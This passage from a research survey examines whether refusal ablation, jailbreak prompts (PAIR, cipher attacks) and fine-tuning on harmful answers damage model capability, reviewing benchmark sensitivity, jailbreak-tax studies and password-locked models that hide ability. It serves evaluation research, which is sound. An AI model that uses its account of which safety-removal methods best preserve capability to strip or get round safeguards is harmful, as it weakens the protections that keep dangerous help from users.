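People use language models to write programs, solve problems in many steps and carry out long tasks unattended, but the five short tests involve none of this. A modified model could therefore get worse at these tasks while keeping its scores on all five tests, even if the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a loss of two points on each. Papers usually conclude from such scores that the model's general capability is intact.

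The conclusion therefore also depends on an edit damaging all abilities about equally, so that a loss anywhere would lower the short-test scores too. One reason to doubt this is that, after Halloran trained it further, Llama-3.1-8B lost 49 points on instruction following but no more than 11 on any multiple-choice test.

### Why correlated benchmarks don't support the premise

The correlation between benchmark scores, which is the usual argument for relying on a small benchmark suite, comes from differences between whole models. Larger models trained on more text are better at almost everything, so a model that does well on school science tends to do well on mathematics and code too. A safety-removal edit changes neither the model's size nor its original training, so the damage needn't follow the same pattern. Similarly, healthy people's scores on different mental tests correlate, yet a stroke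 can take away someone's speech and leave most other abilities alone.

In a simplified model, the score on test *j* is the sum of a general ability *G* and an ability *sⱼ* that only this test needs:

score on test *j* = *G* + *sⱼ*

Suppose that across ordinary models *G* has a standard deviation of 10 points, each *sⱼ* has a standard deviation of 3 points, and all are independent. The correlation between any two tests is then 10² / (10² + 3²), or 0.92. An edit that lowers *G* lowers every score, but an edit that lowers only the ability specific to mathematics leaves the other scores unchanged. The 0.92 correlation reflects how much *G* varies between models, so it can't be used to predict which term an edit will change. Finding that out requires editing models and testing several abilities.

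### Harder tests after refusal ablation

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four reasoning models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (a small set of very hard reasoning problems), before and after refusal ablation. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score.

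If the edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, ten or more of the twelve scores would fall about 2% of the time, though three tests of the same model aren't fully independent. The individual losses are much less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a model that solves 10 instead of 12 has a relative loss of 17%. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the version of the edit that produced the most compliance while most replies stayed coherent. They didn't search for one that preserved the benchmark scores, so a different version might have done less damage.

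They ran no short tests on these models, so their results can't show whether a short test would have missed the loss. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) allows that comparison ("abliteration" is a popular name for refusal ablation). Young applied three publicly available tools to three chat models and scored the resulting models on MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K (school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic).

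One tool lowered Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score from 70.9% to 52.1%, its MMLU score from 68.0% to 66.5% and its HellaSwag score from 78.6% to 77.1%. Corrected for chance, the relative losses are 26.5% on GSM8K, where guessing almost never works, 3.6% on MMLU and 2.9% on HellaSwag. Both multiple-choice drops exceed 2.5 unpaired standard errors, so those tests did detect some damage, but someone who saw only their scores would have estimated the loss at about 1.5 points.

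The other two tools changed Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by +1.5 and −0.4 points, and neither lowered the three models' average score by more than 0.3 points. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may partly share the same circuits. If they do, the other two tools' results suggest that an edit can often avoid the shared part. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the main results count refusals only for the first tool, and the other two may have removed less refusal. Young also required GSM8K answers in an exact format, so some of the 18.8-point drop may come from correct answers in the wrong format.

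In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested a public version of Gemma 3 12B with its refusals ablated, and made 24 versions of their own military model, edited at increasing strengths. The table gives the relative change in each score for Gemma and a strongly edited version of the military model. Both of these models answered more than 90% of a set of military questions that veterans had written to provoke refusals.

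| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Military model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | −1.2% | −1.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | −3.6% | −1.4% |
| IFEval | −8.0% | +5.8% |
| TruthfulQA | −17.1% | −17.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | −17.7% | −7.8% |
| GSM8K | −18.2% | +0.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | −27.8% | −11.8% |

ARC-Challenge is the only one of these tests in the usual suite, and neither model's score on it changed much. The military model in the table lost 1.4% on ARC-Challenge but an average of 14.3% on ten private tests of military knowledge, the subject its developers had trained it for.

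The two models also lost different abilities. Gemma's GSM8K score fell by almost a fifth, while the military model's showed no statistically significant fall at any of the 24 strengths. No single test could safely have replaced the rest. The multiple-choice format doesn't fully explain the missed losses, because scores on TruthfulQA, which FitzGerald and colleagues ran as multiple-choice, fell by 17% in both models.

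Faulty answer extraction probably doesn't explain the military model's losses. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases that the original model got right and a heavily edited version got wrong, and found that the edited version's reasoning was just as long but more often wrong. But they report only relative changes, so readers can't correct for guessing without the original scores. If a model started at 40% on a four-option test such as GPQA, losing 27.8% of its score would mean losing 11 points, or about three quarters of its margin over chance. They also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and argue for training such models without the unwanted refusals in the first place, so large losses from editing would support their argument.

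The largest of these studies found much smaller losses. Young's 2026 study scored 42 modified models, made from ten originals, on five tests that require written answers. Two of them, HumanEval and MBPP, ask for short Python programs. Averaging the published changes over the 42 models gives:

| Test | Questions | Average change, in points | Largest drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | −0.6 | 4.7 |
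| GSM8K | 500 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| IFEval | 541 | −0.2 | 3.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| MBPP | 500 | −1.3 | 13.2 |

These averages are good evidence that refusal ablation can be done without much harm to mathematics, instruction following or code. The exceptions still matter when judging a single model. One version of OLMo-2-32B fell from 44.0% to 30.8% on MBPP, a drop of more than four unpaired standard errors, while its scores fell by only 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.2 points on GSM8K.

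This model may not have lost the ability to program, because its HumanEval score fell by only 3.7 points, or six problems. Young put three solved examples before each MBPP problem and none before the HumanEval problems, so the edit may have changed how the model responds to examples. Running the saved programs and reading some of the failures would show whether the code was wrong or only in the wrong form.

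Two further edits, which Young made as controls, did more damage. The edit of Gemma-4-31B lowered its score by 53.0 points on HumanEval (more than half of its original score), 33.6 on MBPP, 10.4 on IFEval and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro. The average loss over the five tests was 21.4 points, which implies a change of only about 0.3 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The control edit of OLMo-2-32B showed a milder version of the same pattern. Its scores fell by 13.4 and 19.2 points on the two coding tests and by an average of under 3 points on the other three.

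The strength of the edits probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Young accepted an edit only if it barely changed the probabilities of a reply's first token, and the 42 modified models still refused 31.5% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 80.2% for the originals. But an edit can remove more refusals without causing a large loss of capability. Young also tested eight modified models published by other people. Four of them refused less often than any of Young's own versions of the same original, and their mean scores over the five tests stayed within a point of the original's. The loss seems to depend heavily on the particular model and edit, so an average from other people's models can't replace a test of the model in question.

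### The case for a cheap proxy

Each added test takes time and computing power, so it would help if one test could stand in for the others. TamperBench provides the most direct evidence, because Hossain and colleagues measured how scores change together when someone tampers with a model. They tested six models against eight attacks, which gave 48 model-attack pairs. MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least a tenth of their original value in 28 pairs. In 22 to 25 of those 28 pairs (79% to 89%), scores also fell by at least a tenth on each of four other tests: IFEval, MT-Bench, the mathematics test Minerva-Math and the coding part of LiveBench.

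This supports using MMLU-Pro as a warning sign. If the score drops sharply after tampering, other abilities have probably dropped too, and a researcher who wants to discard ruined models can stop testing there, as Hossain and colleagues do.

To support the claim that "utility is preserved", we need to know how often the other abilities held when MMLU-Pro held. The 79% to 89% figures cover only the 28 pairs in which MMLU-Pro fell, not the other 20. Suppose mathematics fell in 24 of the 28 pairs. That result is compatible with very different results in the other 20. If mathematics fell in one of them, it would have held in 95% of the pairs where MMLU-Pro held, and a stable MMLU-Pro score would be reassuring. If it fell in 12, it would have held in only 40%. Even if mathematics had held in all 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, because the sample is so small.

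Young's 2026 results partly show how often a model with a stable multiple-choice score loses ability elsewhere. None of the 42 modified models lost a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. Three lost more than a tenth of their MBPP score, though only one of those losses is clearly larger than noise when judged from the totals. None lost that much on GSM8K, IFEval or HumanEval. In that study, a stable MMLU-Pro score was a fairly good sign that a model had kept its other measured abilities. But Young had selected the edits for being gentle, and the rate of missed losses might be much higher for the heavier edits that FitzGerald and colleagues or Yamaguchi and colleagues made.

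The correlations have the same limitation. Across TamperBench's 48 pairs, the rank correlation between the change in MMLU-Pro and the change in most other capability tests was between 0.46 and 0.69. Squaring these values suggests that the ranking on one test explains between a fifth and a half of the variation in the ranking on the other. Badly damaged models contribute much of that agreement, since a model that has collapsed does poorly on everything. Among Young's 42 gently edited models, the rank correlation between the changes in MMLU-Pro and MBPP is about 0.05. Many of those changes are noise, which would weaken any correlation. Still, within the range where a paper would report preserved utility, the size of the MMLU-Pro change did not predict the change in coding performance.

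TamperBench's correlations don't cover any of the five short tests, so they don't justify relying on a stable WinoGrande score. MMLU-Pro often requires several steps of reasoning, so it should detect damage that CoLA or OpenBookQA would miss. Hossain and colleagues call combining several tests the most robust choice. They describe MBPP as a weak proxy on its own, and found that scores on a test of biology research skills didn't follow MMLU-Pro scores at all.

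Compression can also cause losses that multiple-choice or easy tests miss. Dutta and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B wrote worse answers when compressed to 8 bits, although its MMLU score barely changed. Kaplan found that Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to three bits, kept its performance on easy arithmetic but not on harder mathematics.

A proxy can also fail in the opposite direction. When Hossain and colleagues applied one defence to a small Llama model, its replies remained about as helpful on the defence's own rating scale, but its MMLU-Pro score collapsed because the model kept repeating the answer to one of the solved examples in the prompt. The same happened when they trained the model on the same data without the defence's special treatment, so ordinary further training had caused the drop.

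### Small losses over long tasks

Short tests, such as WinoGrande with its single-sentence questions, have become less like actual use as models have taken on longer work. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the longest horizon among public models at 27 hours, on a set of new and harder tasks.

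Over a long task, small losses multiply. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, one failure ruins the task and the failures are independent, the chance of finishing is *p*¹⁰⁰. Here is the result for an original model that gets 99.5% of its steps right:

| Loss per step, in points | Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 99.5% | 60.6% |
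| 0.1 | 99.4% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 36.6% |
| 1.0 | 98.5% | 22.1% |
| 2.0 | 97.5% | 8.0% |

A loss of one point per step removes almost two thirds of the model's successes on long tasks. The five short tests could miss a loss that small, because at a 10% flip rate they can't reliably detect a one-point drop even with all their questions pooled.

This example only illustrates scale, because a one-point drop on a benchmark doesn't imply a one-point drop in success per step. Most steps in a real task are easier than an exam question, and the edit may not affect them at all. Real agents also notice some of their mistakes and try again. If the original model repairs 90% of its errors, its rate of unrepaired failures falls from 0.5% to 0.05% per step, and it finishes 95% of the tasks. A modified model that fails on 1.5% of steps and repairs the same share of its errors finishes 86%. If the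 edit also lowers the repaired share to 80%, the modified model finishes 74%.

So the outcome depends on the ability to recognise and recover from one's own mistakes, which none of the short tests measures. None of the refusal-ablation studies described here tested the models on agent tasks, so their scores don't show whether a modified model could still complete long tasks.

### Which tests to add first

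A researcher with limited time should begin with tests that are quick to run, can be scored by a program, and have already revealed losses in modified models. One clear failure is enough to reject a claim that little capability was lost, and the slower tests then become optional. The table gives the smallest drop that each main candidate test can detect 80% of the time when 10% of the answers flip.

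| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K (full test set) | 1,319 | 2.2 |
| MBPP (500 problems, as in Young's study) | 500 | 3.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.1 |

Instruction following is the first thing to check, because IFEval is short, needs no judge and revealed the largest loss in Halloran's study. Passing is only limited evidence that a model kept its capabilities, since the program checks only the form of a reply. If a prompt requires 25 sentences, a model could pass by writing 25 sentences of nonsense. The military model's IFEval score rose even as its knowledge declined.

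The next test is multi-step mathematics, which exposed the losses in Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. GSM8K is suitable for small models, but strong models score close to its maximum (the original Gemma-4-31B scored 96.6%), so it might not show a loss on harder problems. AIME is better for strong models, but it has only 30 problems, so each one needs several attempts, and even then only a large loss can be detected. Rerunning the original model is especially important here, because written solutions can change between identical runs.

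A separate code test is useful because the largest losses in Young's 2026 study were in code, and the mathematics scores did not reveal them. MBPP and HumanEval together have 664 problems, enough to detect a drop as small as about 3 points. The researcher should count programs that fail to run separately from those that run but give a wrong result, to help distinguish a change in format from a loss of programming ability. The OLMo-2-32B case shows why this distinction matters.

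The next test should be of long generation. Letter scoring can't detect repetition or unfinished answers, because the model never writes anything. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that unfinished chains of reasoning became more common in all four models under the version of the edit used for the benchmarks, rising from 2.4% to 4.1% in GPT-OSS-20B. Under another version, 39.9% of that model's reasoning never finished, and some of it ran in endless loops or turned into gibberish. They measured this on harmful prompts that the original models refused, so the rates on ordinary work could be quite different. A researcher can give the original and edited models a few hundred harmless requests that call for long answers, then compare how many replies hit the token limit, how many repeat themselves and how many a reader finds incoherent.

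MT-Bench, in which another model grades the answers, may add little for a researcher who has already run IFEval. In TamperBench, changes in the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.92, so the researcher would learn more by testing longer replies.

A measurement that takes less compute can help decide which models to put through the long test. The researcher takes the original model's complete answers to harmless prompts and calculates how much less probable each token is under the modified model. Young did this for 56 modified models with 350 prompts, and models that differed more from the original tended to have lost more capability (a rank correlation of −0.48). The more common shortcut compares only the first token of each reply, and its correlation with capability change was −0.03. The public Gemma 3 12B that lost 27.8% on GPQA Diamond had looked nearly unchanged on a first-token measure.

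Agent tasks come last because they cost the most to run and produce the noisiest scores. They're worth running if the claim concerns what someone could do with the modified model over hours of work. Each task should have an outcome that a program can check, and both models need the same tools, time limit and number of attempts. The most useful tasks are those the original model completes about half the time, because its score has room to fall and the tasks are not so easy that a weaker model would also finish them. With 100 tasks and a 20% flip rate, the smallest detectable drop is about 11 points. That would be poor sensitivity for a short test, but the real loss on long tasks may well be that large if errors compound.

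## Measuring ability on the tasks the model used to refuse

People remove a model's safety training to get answers it would otherwise refuse to give, but the benchmarks described so far consist mostly of questions the original model already answered. A modified model could keep its scores on all of them and still give vague, wrong or invented replies to the requests it used to refuse. A model complies with a request when it attempts an answer, but it helps competently only if the answer is correct and complete enough to use.

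It is hard to measure directly how well a model performs tasks it used to refuse. Few people have the expertise to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and researchers usually can't test them. Calculating a loss also requires a score from before the safety removal, but the original model refuses the tasks. A version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse could provide that score, but researchers outside the company that built the model rarely have one.

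Most studies use other language models to grade answers, and these grades can be unreliable. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels. In one of its two datasets, human annotators counted only 73 of 330 answers as successful, though none were refusals. The best grader agreed with the annotators on 95.2% of these answers. Of the answers another grader marked as successful, the annotators judged about a third to be failures.

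Small graders can also make the opposite mistake and miss successful attacks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes a small grader that agreed with a much stronger one on nearly four fifths of replies but under-reported successful attacks by a factor of more than twenty, because it classed compliant replies as evasive. The study didn't test whether any of the compliant answers would work in practice. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent successes are hallucinations, and a grader without knowledge of the subject may miss them.

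### Teaching models to refuse questions with known answers

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions, such as mathematics questions. These have known answers, so a program can mark the responses, and the model's score before it was made to refuse serves as the baseline.

The researchers induced refusals in three ways. They gave the model standing instructions not to answer questions on a topic, or trained it further to refuse them. They also reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. To check that strange wording alone didn't make the problems unsolvable, they wrote other versions about unicorns and magic potions.

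The main experiments used Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The table shows how well the 70-billion-parameter model did before it learned to refuse.

| Test | Content | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity | 79.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,000 school word problems | 93.9% |
| MATH, level 1 | Easiest competition problems | 90.1% |
| MATH, level 3 | Intermediate competition problems | 77.1% |
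| MATH, level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 44.5% |

The models mostly refused as intended. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems when instructed to and 95.5% after being trained to, although the smallest model refused only 69.5% when instructed. Training the models to refuse mathematics did little damage to their other abilities. The smallest model scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions after this training, compared with 83.6% before. Nikolić and colleagues then tried eight attacks, seven that used prompts and one that used further training.

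### The jailbreak tax

For each attack, they calculated how often the model answered and how accurate its answers were:

share answered = questions answered / all questions

accuracy when answered = correct answers / questions answered

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy when answered) / baseline accuracy

The tax is the relative loss in score, with the score after the attack calculated only on the questions the model answered. Nikolić and colleagues left out refusals to separate the quality of the answers from how often the attack works. If refusals counted as errors, an attack that worked half the time would appear to halve the model's ability even if the answers were as good as before.

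Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 mathematics problems right. It then learns to refuse them all, and two invented attacks get past the refusal:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 400 | 950 |
| Correct answers | 340 | 570 |
| Share answered | 40% | 95% |
| Accuracy when answered | 85% | 60% |
| Jailbreak tax | 5.6% | 33.3% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 34% | 57% |

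Attack A has a much smaller tax, but attack B gets more correct answers. Someone with one question and one attempt would do better with attack B. Someone who can rephrase a refused question and try again might prefer attack A, because the answers it does give are more likely to be correct. Reporting only the tax would make attack A look better, while reporting only the share answered would favour attack B.

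### From almost no loss to 92%

The simplest attack on the instructed 70-billion-parameter model didn't reduce its accuracy on biology or mathematics, and further training largely preserved both. But an attack called PAIR had a 91% tax on GSM8K, meaning accuracy on the problems the model answered fell from 93.9% to about 8%. The highest tax in the paper is 92%, also for mathematics. Guessing among WMDP's four options limits the tax on biology to about 68%.

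An attack's success rate didn't predict how much it reduced the model's accuracy. On the biology questions, further training and PAIR got the model to answer about equally often, but PAIR reduced accuracy far more.

Harder problems didn't consistently have a higher tax either. PAIR removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest MATH problems, but its tax was even higher on GSM8K, the easiest of the mathematics tests relative to the model's ability.

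Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models did no better at keeping their accuracy. A later study of stronger models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion. It applied 28 prompt-based attacks to five of Anthropic's Claude models and scored them on five science tests. The average relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with its reasoning effort at maximum. Almost two thirds of the 7.7% comes from one test on DNA cloning, and the reported scores on that test are all consistent with it having only 33 questions.

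The choice of attacks probably explains part of the disagreement. In 19 of the 28 attacks, the question or the answer was in cipher, and Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. A model that can't read the question has little chance of answering it. But decoding isn't the whole explanation, because the other attacks also lowered Haiku 4.5's performance much more than that of the stronger models.

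Zhu and colleagues also measured a slightly different quantity. They counted every question, including any the model didn't answer, and for each attack they used the best of ten ways of asking. They found larger losses on tests that need more reasoning, but they call this pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests. Their results are the better evidence for strong models. The strongest attack they tried reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%, and they advise developers not to count on attacks making a model less capable.

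### Where the tax can mislead

The questions a model answers after an attack may be easier than the ones it still refuses. In the invented example, suppose the original model had solved 392 (98%) of the 400 problems that the model answered after attack A. The fair comparison is then 98% to 85%, a relative loss of 13.3% instead of 5.6%. Researchers can avoid this error by scoring the original model on only the questions that the attacked model answered.

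The estimate of the tax is also less precise when the model answers few of the questions. One attack got the 70-billion-parameter model to answer fewer than 200 of the 1,000 biology questions. At an accuracy of about 79%, that gives a 95% confidence interval for the tax of at least seven percentage points either way, so a small measured tax could be noise.

Artificial refusal may also differ from refusal learned in ordinary safety training. A model newly trained to refuse mathematics has learned one narrow rule, while ordinary safety training covers many subjects and may be harder to undo cleanly. The reworded problems partly address this because they trigger a model's existing safety training. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Two attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

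However, a model can solve arithmetic problems about bombs without knowing how to make one, so these problems show whether an attack interferes with reasoning but not whether the model has dangerous knowledge. The biosecurity questions come closer to testing that knowledge, but picking one of four options is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure.

The accuracy lost under a prompt-based attack is also a poor guide to the damage from an edit. The prompt changes the model's input, and the original ability returns when the prompt is removed. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69). An edited model receives the question as the user wrote it, so it avoids that loss, but damage to its weights can affect every request, including harmless ones.

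### Edited and further-trained models

Further training was the only attack in the study by Nikolić and colleagues that changed the model's weights. They trained the model on correct answers in the subject it had learned to refuse, which may have taught it some mathematics or biology as well as ending the refusals. The attack's low tax gives some support to the claim that safety removal preserves ability, but any such learning would hide a loss.

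In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer a way to tell whether training uncovers an existing ability or teaches a new one. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so they knew the hidden ability existed and how good it was. On tasks with long answers, such as coding, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of that ability without the password. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an existing ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, so the inference is less secure for them.

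The same problem arises in *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026), a study of removing refusals for authorised security work. The paper sets rules for what researchers may claim from different results. If refusals fall but scores on the security tasks don't rise, only the refusals have changed. If those scores rise and general ability holds steady, the removal recovered useful ability. If general ability falls, refusal and competence may be entangled, but if a random edit has the same effect, the damage isn't specific to refusal. In tests on three small Qwen models, training on security tasks raised the average security score from 0.46 to 0.87 whether or not the training also targeted refusals, so much of that gain probably came from learning the tasks.

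Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, apply a similar idea to real refusals. They modified Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by refusal ablation, training on harmful answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests and how many of the compliant answers passed an automated validity check using the evaluators from *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*.

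| Version | Llama: complied | Llama: valid when it complied | Qwen: complied | Qwen: valid when it complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3% | 93.3% | 23.6% | 84.0% |
| Refusal ablation | 77.6% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 78.3% |
| Training on harmful answers | 46.0% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 80.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.7% | 82.4% | 74.4% | 75.5% |

Every modified model gave a smaller share of valid answers than its original, but these drops don't measure a jailbreak tax because the two shares come from different sets of requests. The originals answered fewer than a quarter of the requests, probably the milder ones. If the ablated Llama still answered all the requests its original had answered, and did so equally well, about 70% of its answers to the requests the original refused were valid. The original might have done no better on those refused requests if it had answered them.

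The validity check may also miss serious damage. Training on harmful answers reduced Llama's GSM8K score from 76.9% to 2.4%, yet two thirds of its compliant answers still passed the check. These requests may need little reasoning, or the check may accept weak answers. A high validity rate therefore doesn't show that the model could help with a difficult task.

Training a model to comply can also make it answer questions that have no answer. Kabir and Tiganj asked the models about things that don't exist. The original Llama accepted the false premise 16.0% of the time, the ablated version 12.5%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning 97.0%. A little more training, which rewarded the reinforcement-learning version for admitting what it couldn't do, cut its rate to 2.0%, while its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 80.7% to 75.6%. How often a model complies is therefore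 weak evidence of whether it can identify the limits of its knowledge.

To measure the jailbreak tax of refusal ablation, researchers could train a copy of the original model to refuse mathematics, ablate the refusal, and give the same problems to the original and the ablated copy. Ablating the original directly, without the refusal training, would show how much of any loss comes from the edit alone. Researchers would need to report the share of problems the ablated copy answered, the accuracy of those answers, and the original's accuracy on the same problems.

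For requests that are actually harmful, the baseline is missing mainly because researchers lack access to less restricted models. At least one developer has such a model, since Zhu and colleagues used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4.6 in a preliminary test on long biology tasks. The variant scored 58.6% without an attack and lost an average of 40% of that score across nine attacks, far more than on the short tests. Nikolić and colleagues want developers to give researchers access to unrestricted versions, and they suggest cybersecurity as a subject in which harmful tasks can be graded reliably.
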